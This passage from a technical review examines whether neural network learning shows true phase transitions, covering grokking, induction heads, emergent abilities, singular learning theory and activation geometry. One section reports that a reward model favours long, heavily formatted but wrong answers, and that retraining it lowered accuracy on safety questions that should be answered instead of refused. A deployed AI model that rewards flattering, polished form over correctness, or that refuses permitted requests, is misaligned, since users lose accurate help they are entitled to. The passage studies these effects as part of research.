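Neither calculation includes the delay seen in grokking, because both treat the networks as always at equilibrium. The transition depends on noise, data and width, not on training time. The theory also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between memorised and unseen examples. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out the generalization phenomena", although they report that the same change in the neurons also occurs with finite data sets. They have derived a first-order transition in what the neurons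 represent, but this may or may not be what happens when a transformer groks.

### The search for a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier in a one-layer transformer that does grok. It learned arithmetic modulo 67 from half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers. They used the Wang–Landau method, which Yang and colleagues had already applied to other networks, to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

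If a barrier separated memorisation from generalisation, very few weight settings would have intermediate test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found no such shortage. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the number of accessible states does not drop sharply between memorisation and generalisation, and that the training loss falls steadily. Most of the volume at low training loss belongs to networks that generalise. Yet AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that Zhang and colleagues used, keeps the network in the much smaller memorising region for a long time.

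Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and compare it to the ageing of glass. If a liquid cools fast enough, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then drift very slowly towards a more stable one. Memorisation corresponds to the rapid cooling, because the training loss falls before the weights can spread into the larger region, and grokking corresponds to the slow drift.

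Two interventions support this view. When the researchers fixed the length of the weight vector at 30, grokking disappeared, and trained networks were much closer to the typical weights at the same loss. They also built an optimiser, WanD, based on the Wang–Landau method. Networks trained with WanD generalised almost without delay and often ended with long weight vectors, which contradicts the theory that grokking happens only because weight decay must first shrink the weights.

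The missing barrier is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues used test accuracy as their order parameter. Many different networks share the same test accuracy, and adding up their volumes can hide a barrier that another order parameter would reveal. They also tested only one prime, so they couldn't see whether a barrier grows with the size of the problem.

The two results may be compatible. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the barrier lies between the two states of a single neuron. In the mixed phase, neurons can cross it one at a time, so the network can pass through a long series of mixtures. Test accuracy could then rise through intermediate values, each produced by many weight settings, even if each neuron jumps. The studies also differ in that Rubin and colleagues consider shallow networks at equilibrium with strong noise, while Zhang and colleagues consider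 a transformer in ordinary training. The measurement by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to the original experiment because their network did grok, but it rules out only a barrier in test accuracy.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) gives a third account, in which grokking is an escape from a metastable state. The weights move along a few directions while the loss surface becomes steeper in the others. In this account, the barrier is the curvature around the training path. It can exist without a dip in entropy, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the glass picture.

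### Grokking at different sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the tests most systematically, in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They kept one small transformer and its training settings fixed, and used the prime $p$ as the system size and $f$, the fraction of the addition table that the network trains on, as the control parameter.

To compute the order parameter, $m$, they ran held-out examples through the trained network and measured how the activations varied. They divided the variance along the five directions where the activations varied most by the variance along all the others, then took the logarithm. This number rises when a few regular patterns replace a diffuse representation, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the network's answers.

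Bi and colleagues first trained 50 networks at each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. The rise in $m$ became steeper as $p$ grew, always near the same fraction. For a stricter test they calculated a version of the *Binder cumulant*, a standard tool for locating transitions:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the averages run over the 50 networks. It depends on the shape of the distribution of $m$ but is unaffected by a change of units. At a transition this shape should be the same for all large systems, so the curves of $U$ against $f$ for different sizes should cross at one point. In a crossover they have no common crossing. The curves crossed near $f = 0.39$. A finer search with six primes up to 397 put the crossing near 0.418 and narrowed the spread of the crossings from 0.057 to 0.019.

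The researchers also measured how much $m$ varies between networks. This variation peaks near the threshold. As size grows, the peak should increase without limit in a transition but level off in a crossover. To test this, the researchers fitted the peak with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off, using the same number of free constants for each. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing fits, favoured the power law by 11.4 in the first search and 16.8 in the second.

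A difference of 16.8 normally counts as overwhelming, but this one comes from very few data points. If the fit used one peak for each of the six primes, the power law's squared error was about a sixteenth of the alternative's. The alternative was also easy to beat, because its formula, a constant times $1 - e^{-bp}$, cannot grow faster than linearly in $p$. If the peaks grow faster than that over the measured range, the power law fits better even if they level off later. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against one simple alternative, not every possible crossover.

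They could not determine whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest primes, the lowest value of $U$ was negative, which means that a few networks had far higher values of $m$ than the rest. That could happen if those networks had already jumped to a second state. But the histograms of $m$ had only one peak, so they did not clearly show two coexisting groups.

The largest prime was only about seven times the smallest, and the transformer stayed the same size. At much larger primes the network might run out of capacity, and a different limit would then apply. The order parameter was also measured at the end of training, so the study supports a transition in how much data the network needs to find the regular solution. How long the network takes to find it is a separate question.

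### Copying heads

Attention in a transformer consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, each with its own weights. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described one kind, the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a story and "Harry" comes up again, the induction head makes "Potter" more likely as the next word.

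This takes two steps in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Potter" now also carries "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the position that carries "Harry" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly during training in models of many sizes. They also presented evidence that these heads help models learn from examples in the prompt.

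In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive how the first step appears. Their network has one attention head and has to output the previous token at every position. The control parameter is $P$, the number of training sequences. In the main example, each sequence has 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five.

The researchers treat the attention pattern as the macrostate and add up the probabilities, given the training data, of all the weights that produce it. They then write the pattern as a mixture of two simple patterns, one in which every position attends equally to all the others and one in which each position attends only to the position before it. The amounts of the two patterns are the order parameters, which the researchers use to calculate the training loss.

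The free energy is proportional to the sequence length $L$, so fluctuations around its minimum become negligible for long sequences. The derivation also assumes infinitely wide token vectors and strong regularisation. These limits remove the random differences between individual networks and data sets.

In standard attention, the softmax function forces the attention from each position to sum to one, so more copying means less uniform attention, leaving a single order parameter. Its free energy has two minima, one for uniform attention and one for copying. With little data, the uniform minimum is lower. The two are equally deep at about 300 sequences, and above that the copying minimum is lower and the loss drops suddenly. For long sequences, the threshold grows as $L\ln^2 L$, so going from 25 to 50 tokens takes roughly three times as much data.

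Lavie and colleagues tested this with both a noisy form of SGD, which samples from the Gibbs distribution the theory assumes, and ordinary training with Adam. With both methods, the attention patterns jumped near 300 sequences. When the researchers changed the sequence length and the vocabulary size, the threshold moved as the formula predicted. This is better evidence than a single steep curve because the theory gave the position of the jump in advance for a range of networks.

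The evidence for a barrier is only theoretical. Just past a first-order threshold, some runs should remain stuck in the old state, but every Adam run with softmax attention reached the deeper minimum. The barrier may be too low to trap a network of this size, or Adam may get around it.

The same task gives a different result with *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax. Uniform attention appears first, through a continuous transition. Lavie and colleagues give two values for its threshold, about 23 sequences from the formula and about 100 in their description of the experiments. Copying then develops gradually through a crossover at around 320 sequences. The free energy of linear attention stays the same if the whole attention pattern changes sign. The first transition breaks this symmetry by fixing the sign, so the second change has no exact symmetry left to break.

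A copying skill can thus appear suddenly or gradually, depending on one function in the network. Lavie and colleagues argue that monitoring a model can't reveal that a skill is about to appear through a first-order transition, because such a transition gives no advance signal. But Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for rare neurons with unusual weights, which should become more common as the threshold approaches. Zohar Ringel co-wrote both papers. The disagreement may depend on what is monitored, since a distribution's average can stay flat while its extremes already show the second state.

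The theory does not yet cover the induction heads of real language models. It describes one head in one layer, with random tokens and explicit training answers. It also varies the amount of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw the heads form as training progressed.

### Abilities that appear with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models performed near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

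Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95% to 99% in three successive models, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 60% to 90%. The models improve steadily, but the improvement looks sudden because the score gives no credit for partly correct answers.

A calculation shows that this leap is a crossover. If the error rate per token is inversely proportional to the number of parameters $N$, the share of $k$-token answers that are correct is about $e^{-ck/N}$, where $c$ is a constant. This share rises from 10% to 90% as the model grows 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers move the rise to larger models but don't make it sharper on a logarithmic scale, so the leap fails the third test.

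That test is hard to apply to emergent abilities in any case, because model size is the control parameter and so can't also serve as the size of the system. Researchers would have to increase something else, such as the length of the problem, and check whether the ability then appears over a narrower range of model sizes.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on random variation between training runs. It compares many models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On one task, adding numbers longer than any in the training data, the scores at many model sizes fell into a high group and a low group. As model size increased, scores changed smoothly for some seeds but jumped from the low group to the high one for others.

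A strict score can widen a gap between two runs only if the runs already differ. The two groups therefore suggest that some models had found a general method and others had not. Scale changes the chance of success, which *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes as increasing with model size.

Scaling curves can make a gradual change look sudden, because large models are usually trained only once at each size. If a training run has a 40% chance of success at one size and a 60% chance at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The plot would then show a new ability appearing suddenly, although the probability of success had risen by only 20 percentage points.

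*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* investigates the cause inside Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task requires. This finding brings the debate closer to the copying-head theory, because researchers can measure an attention pattern separately from the score.

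One would expect two groups of runs near a first-order transition, but finding them doesn't prove there is one. At equilibrium, both groups would be common only in a narrow range around the threshold. Both appear at many model sizes, which suggests instead that some runs get stuck, and this can happen with or without a transition.

### One decisive item in a large set

*Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, 2026) analyses a case in which the starting point determines the outcome of training. Each training example is a "bag" of $n$ items, such as the patches of a tissue sample, and its label depends only on the highest-scoring item. The training data don't identify that item. To learn by gradient descent, the model replaces the maximum with a softmax average, whose sharpness $\lambda$ it also learns.

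In some bags, one item points in the direction the model has to learn, and all the others are random. The result depends on whether this item or the crowd gets most of the softmax weight. Let $u$ be the overlap between the learned direction and the true one, $\rho$ the strength of the special item and $d$ the number of dimensions. The special item contributes $e^{\lambda u\rho d}$ to the softmax sum. At low sharpness, the $n$ random items together contribute about

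$$n\,e^{\lambda^2 d/2} = e^{d(\alpha + \lambda^2/2)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln n}{d}.$$

Both exponents are proportional to $d$, so in a large system the bigger one takes practically all the weight. The special item wins if

$$u\rho > \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Below this threshold the model's output does not depend on $u$, so the gradient contains no information about the right direction and learning stalls. In the simulations ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\rho = 1.2$ and a starting sharpness of 0.2), the threshold is an overlap of 0.29. Two random directions in 150 dimensions typically overlap by 0.08, so a random start would almost always fall below the threshold.

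The model has a second transition at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\alpha}$, or 0.32 here. Above this sharpness, the largest few terms dominate the sum over the random items, and making the softmax sharper hardly changes the result. If the special item does not outweigh the random items by that point, the gradient for $\lambda$ vanishes as well. Physicists call this a *freezing transition*, after the same effect in a model of disordered materials.

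Levien and GrandPre ran gradient descent from a range of starting overlaps. As they increased $d$ from 22 to 150 at fixed $\alpha$, runs that started above and below the threshold separated more clearly, as the theory predicts. Away from the threshold, the theory's error shrinks as $\ln d/d$.

The result may explain why otherwise identical runs can end in two groups, because a small difference at the start may determine whether the gradient contains any useful signal. Levien and GrandPre don't apply it to language models, and their simulations use random Gaussian data. Softmax attention has a similar structure, but the abilities of language models may have quite different causes.

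### Two sizes are too few

Some papers use the term "phase transition" without testing for one. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compares the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reason step by step. For legal questions, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation falls from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For mathematics it is 501 in both models, and for science it barely changes. Anderson describes the change in legal reasoning as a phase transition to a "crystalline" state and says that mathematics and science remain "liquid".

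The order parameter is reasonable because it is measured separately from any test score. But with only two model sizes, we can't tell whether the number of directions fell suddenly or gradually between them, or whether the change sharpens in larger systems. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size was not the only difference. The drop from 501 to 274 may well be real, but this comparison doesn't establish that it is a phase transition.

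| Case | Control parameter | Order parameter separate from the score | Sharper in larger systems | Two states and a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer networks at equilibrium | Noise, data or width | Yes: overlap of each neuron with the teacher | Yes, in theory and simulation | Yes, for single neurons |
| Transformer that groks during training | Training time | No: test accuracy | No test | No entropy barrier found |
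| Grokking with more training data | Fraction of the addition table | Yes: concentration of activation variance | Yes, over a sevenfold range of primes | Unresolved; the runs form one group |
| Copying head with softmax attention | Number of training sequences | Yes: attention pattern | Yes in theory; experiments confirm the position of the jump | In theory only |
| Copying with linear attention | Number of training sequences | Yes: attention pattern | No: a crossover | No |
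| Emergent abilities, one model per size | Model size | No: task score | No test; strict scoring alone gives a crossover | No test |
| Emergent abilities, many seeds per size | Model size | Partly: attention patterns in the Pythia models | No test | Two groups of runs; no measured barrier |
| One decisive item in a large set | Starting overlap and softmax sharpness | Yes: softmax weight of the decisive item | Yes, in theory and simulation | No test |
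| Legal reasoning in two Llama models | Model size, mixed with a change of release | Yes: number of directions in the activations | No test; only two sizes | No test |

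## Can the geometry of the loss reveal what a network has learned?

To test for a phase transition, researchers have to choose an order parameter, and most of those used in the grokking and copying studies suit only one task. With Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory*, researchers can measure how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution in any network. In small models, changes in this measurement often coincide with new abilities. But the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner rather than SGD, and the measurement doesn't show which ability the network has gained.

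### How volume shrinks with the loss

A network can usually compute the same function with many different weights. For example, if later layers don't use a neuron's output, the weights into that neuron can take any value. A model is *singular* if, at some weight settings, a small step in some direction hardly changes the predictions. Most models in machine learning are singular, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out.

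Gardner calculated the volume of the weights that fit a set of examples. Watanabe's theory is about how fast such a volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Take all the weights near a solution whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the solution's own. For small $\epsilon$, their volume is roughly

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. (At some solutions, a power of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ multiplies the right-hand side.)

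If there is one weight and the loss is $\theta^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ when $\theta$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The width of this interval is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With $d$ weights that all raise the loss in this way, $\lambda = d/2$. A direction in which the loss rises only as $\theta^4$ adds 1/4, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, only the sum of the two weights matters, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than 1. Roughly, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions that the data constrain, with flatter directions counting for less.

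Small differences in $\lambda$ have large effects on volume. When the permitted loss falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the volume falls to a tenth if $\lambda = 1/2$, but to a ten-billionth if $\lambda = 5$.

### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights. After $n$ examples, it multiplies each prior probability by $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the average loss per example, and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is a Gibbs distribution with energy $nL$ and a temperature of 1.

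Near a solution, only weights with an excess loss below about $1/n$ keep much of their probability. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so the probability of the whole neighbourhood is proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n.$$

Here $nL$ is the energy and $-\lambda\ln n$ is the entropy. Watanabe proved the formula for large $n$ under technical conditions. The full version also has smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior probability of the neighbourhood.

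In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to penalize extra parameters. A singular model has a lower $\lambda$, so its penalty is smaller than that of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

Now suppose a network has two solutions, and that B has a loss 0.01 lower than A but a $\lambda$ higher by 5. The difference in free energy is

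$$F_B - F_A = -0.01\,n + 5\ln n.$$

With 1,000 examples, this is +24.5, so A is about 45 billion times as probable as B. The two are equally probable at about 4,170 examples, and at 5,000 B is about 1,700 times as probable. Near the switching point, adding about 520 examples moves the odds from ten to one for A to ten to one for B. A larger gap in $\lambda$ with the same switching point would make the switch sharper.

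The loss term grows in proportion to the number of data points, $n$, while the complexity term grows only with $\log n$. A Bayesian learner therefore tends to start with simple, inaccurate solutions and switch to more complex, accurate ones as data accumulate. It needs no explicit preference for simplicity to do this. It favors simple solutions early on only because more weight settings around them do almost as well.

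### Polygons in a toy network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network simple enough that they could calculate $\lambda$. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is active at a time. The weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

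| Solution | What the network outputs for the sixth input | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | Always zero | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | Always 1/12, its average value | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | A reconstruction, because the input has its own arrow | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here $\lambda$ is half the number of parameter directions that the data constrain. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating all the arrows together doesn't change its output, so the data constrain 17 directions around the 6-gon and $\lambda = 8.5$. Around the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one offset can also vary freely, which leaves 14 constrained directions and $\lambda = 7$.

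The full formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew weights from the Bayesian distribution for different amounts of data and saw the switch between 600 and 700. With the values in the table, the two main terms alone predict a switch near 445, so the smaller terms still matter at this sample size.

They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started 400 of the runs from weights typical of a Bayesian learner that had seen only 100 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for the polygons, and the estimated $\lambda$ typically rose as the loss dropped. Some runs went from a 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon. None went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has the same $\lambda$ as the 5⁺-gon and a lower loss.

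Chen and colleagues propose that when SGD jumps between two solutions, a Bayesian learner would make the same jump at some amount of data. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the jumps they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. The converse is false because a Bayesian learner can switch to a solution that SGD is very unlikely to reach, as with the missing 6-gon.

### Estimating λ by noisy sampling

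Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a realistic network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds it, but only for polynomials in two variables. For larger models, researchers use an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\big].$$

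Here $w^*$ is the trained setting of the weights, and the brackets denote an average over nearby weights $w$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}|w-w^*|^2\Big).$$

This is a Gibbs distribution at temperature $1/(n\beta)$, with an extra term that acts like a spring of strength $\gamma$ and holds the samples near $w^*$.

By the equipartition theorem, random motion in a quadratic loss raises the average loss by half the temperature for each constrained direction. Dividing the total increase by the temperature gives $\lambda$, to which each of these directions contributes 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises as $\theta^4$ contributes 1/4, which is also its correct contribution to $\lambda$.

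Researchers draw the samples by running SGD with extra random noise of equal strength in every direction. They must choose the step size, temperature, spring strength and running time. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned the settings for its different experiments, with step sizes that varied by a factor of 300. The sampler isn't guaranteed to converge. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some solutions, which is impossible for a true $\lambda$, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

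### Developmental stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They split training into stages wherever $\lambda$ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
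|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | The previous-token heads of the induction circuit formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | The induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

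They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best prediction it could make without using the examples, then learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From step 40,000 to 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated $\lambda$ fell substantially in this period, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Simple statistics of the loss curvature did not show clear boundaries between these stages.

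The estimate of $\lambda$ therefore detected changes that the researchers could confirm in other ways, and they found similar stages in runs with other random seeds. This is a correlation in two small models, and the researchers leave open whether changes in $\lambda$ cause changes in behaviour. The theory also defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum of the loss, and a half-trained network has not reached one.

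The simplest version of the theory, in which a learner moves to more complex solutions, has trouble explaining the periods when $\lambda$ fell. In the language model, $\lambda$ fell while the previous-token heads formed. A lower $\lambda$ at the same loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say these stages still lack a full explanation. The transition worked through earlier also depends on the number of examples, whereas their stages follow the number of training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has since extended the approach to reinforcement learning.

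### Susceptibilities

One number for a whole network can't show which part of it has changed. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore measure how individual components respond to a small shift in the data. In physics, the *susceptibility* of a magnet is the change in its magnetisation per unit of a weak outside field. In a network, the "field" is a change in the mixture of training data, such as slightly more computer code. If a fraction $h$ of the data comes from the new source, the susceptibility is

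$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\,\Delta L).$$

Here $\phi$ is the increase in loss when only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, move away from their trained values. $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data.

The second equality is a standard result from statistical mechanics. Changing the mixture multiplies the probability of each weight setting by about $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, so settings that do relatively well on the new data become more probable. This changes the average of $\phi$ only if $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ are correlated. Researchers can therefore predict the response from random fluctuations around the existing model, without retraining it.

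Baker and colleagues applied this to the 16 attention heads of a 3-million-parameter language model and looked for the main patterns in how the heads responded to individual tokens. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. The same split appeared in all four models trained with different seeds. Earlier work had already identified the five heads, so the method recovered a known mechanism.

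*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of responses in a language model with 14 million parameters. About half matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler parts. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Researchers can also work backwards from a desired response to the change in data that should produce it. *Patterning* (2026) used this to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a bracket-matching task, it selected which of two algorithms a model learned by targeting their values of $\lambda$. Because these experiments are interventions, they are stronger evidence than the stage curves for a connection between the geometry and what a network learns. The reasoning still assumes that SGD finds the solutions a Bayesian learner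 would favour.

### The largest models so far

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers during chatbot training, and they often prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when these are wrong. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on a benchmark for this bias, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

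Accuracy on the hard questions, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so the overall score hardly changed. Accuracy also fell by 44 percentage points on easy safety questions that the model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced this drop largely to a small class of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal.

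The result shows that susceptibilities can guide training at this size, but it is not a precise test of the theory. The formula holds for small changes in the data, and this reweighting was strong enough to swap the preferred and rejected answers in about 5% of the pairs. The researchers also tuned the strength of the reweighting and used the same benchmark to set the target and measure success. The same weights reduced the bias of a 27-billion-parameter model, but nobody measured susceptibilities in that model.

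Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write that the largest models in earlier work were this reward model and a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and that nobody had compared the geometry of such large models with an independently known mechanism. To make this comparison, they studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, closes nested brackets. By removing or altering the outputs of its 144 components, they identified 26 that carry out the task. They then measured the geometry of every component at 154 points in training.

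In the finished model, components with a higher estimated $\lambda$ tended to be more important, as measured by removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature also tracked changes in its importance, with a correlation of 0.51. But the correlation barely changed, to 0.50, when the researchers replaced the component's own importance with the median of all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model.

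Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the usual sampler strays far from the trained model, moving each weight by several times its typical size and changing the model's predictions. When they added a spring strong enough to hold the sampler near the trained model, the spring dominated the estimate. When they instead kept only samples that preserved the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the entire estimate. At one setting, everything else typically added about 0.03%.

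This complicates the evidence from smaller models, where $\lambda$ seemed more informative than curvature. In Pythia-1B, the estimate from the straying sampler rose as the model learned to track the distance to the last unclosed bracket, while the strictly local measurements did not. The usual estimator may therefore help detect stages partly because it samples beyond the immediate neighbourhood that defines $\lambda$.

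### Complexity, generalisation and Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. His example is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four or less. The theory applies to this learner, but some ways of arranging the parameters give a complicated polynomial a lower $\lambda$ than a simple one. The learner will then give more weight to the complicated polynomial, although most people would expect it to predict new data less well.

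$\lambda$ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular network, which may have little to do with how simple the resulting function is. Two solutions can also have the same $\lambda$ and behave differently. In the toy network, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon both have a $\lambda$ of 8.5, but only the 6-gon reconstructs the sixth input.

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory thinks it comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than its data require can generalise at all, because $\lambda$ can be far below half the number of parameters. The defender agrees that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks actually generalise on natural data. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré also acknowledges a gap between what deep learning researchers want to know and what the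 theory currently covers.

Skalse does not find it very mysterious that networks can generalise. A Bayesian learner can consider any number of models and still learn well if its prior favours the right ones. He thinks it more promising to study which functions a network's parameters tend to produce, as Mingard and colleagues did. But he accepts that his polynomial example is artificial and that low $\lambda$ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. Both sides expect the theory to be more useful for studying phase transitions and how training proceeds.

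The geometric account of learning still has to show that results about Bayesian learning apply to networks trained with SGD. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood method for singular models, which is a reason to start with it but not evidence that SGD behaves the same way. Grokking is a clear counterexample, because a network can stay in a small memorising region long after a Bayesian learner would have left it.

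A separate difficulty is that Watanabe's formula is derived for a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit, whereas Gardner's calculation increases the size of the machine and the number of examples together. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for networks with very many weights, the formula's error at realistic amounts of data could be exponentially large.

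The formula also depends on directions being exactly flat. A direction with a curvature of one millionth is practically flat for a learner with 1,000 examples, but tightly constrained for one with a billion. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found no gap between steep and flat directions. When they lowered the sampling distribution's temperature by a factor of 100, which has the same effect as adding data, their estimate of $\lambda$ grew roughly 15-fold instead of settling at a fixed value.

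## Does a running language model have measurable macrostates?

The local learning coefficient describes a network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. While a model runs, its activations and the text it writes vary. Researchers have summarised both with a few numbers and found regularities. Two properties of the activations take similar values in very different trained models, and generated text changes from repetition to disorder as the sampling temperature rises. So far, these numbers are of little use for predicting what a model will write, and sampling temperature doesn't act on whole texts as a physical temperature would.

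### Two numbers for a document

Song and colleagues reduce the token vectors of one document at one layer to the two numbers introduced earlier, the *document distinguishability* $u = |\delta|^2/\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}$ and the *document dimension* $d_C = (\operatorname{tr} C)^2/\operatorname{tr} C^2$. Here $\delta$ is the document's offset from the others and $C$ is the covariance of its vectors. If the vectors have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along each of nine others, then $\operatorname{tr} C = 18$ and $\operatorname{tr} C^2 = 90$, so the ten directions count as only $d_C = 3.6$. An offset of length 3 would give $u = 0.95$. Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by a constant leaves both numbers unchanged, so they can be used to compare models of different designs.

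The 96 documents were books, scientific papers and government reports in equal numbers. The researchers ran the first 16,384 tokens of each through eight trained models from five families. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 48 layers. Each layer gives a point in the plane of $u$ and $d_C$, so a document traces a path as it passes through the network. Along these paths, $u$ rose quickly in the early layers and then slowly, while $d_C$ changed little.

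All eight sets of paths ended near $u = 1.08$ and $d_C = 117$. At that point, a document's average is about a third as far from the average of the other documents as a token typically is from its own document's average. The tokens vary along roughly 117 directions, although each vector has between 1,536 and 5,120 components. The models' positions typically differed from the group's centre by only about 20%.

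### Trained and untrained paths

For comparison, Song and colleagues made 156 untrained runs by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers. Small random weights mostly made the tokens of a document nearly identical (large $u$, small $d_C$), while large ones mostly obscured the differences between documents with noise (small $u$, large $d_C$). Fifty-eight runs ended mainly in the first condition, 90 in the second and 8 in the region of the trained models. Runs near the weight scale that divides the two conditions came closest to that region, which fits the earlier finding that networks are easiest to train near the edge of chaos.

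The researchers then fitted an equation for the step from one layer to the next. If $x_t$ is the position at layer $t$, in logarithms of $u$ and $d_C$, and $v_t$ is the step that led there, the next step is

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t.$$

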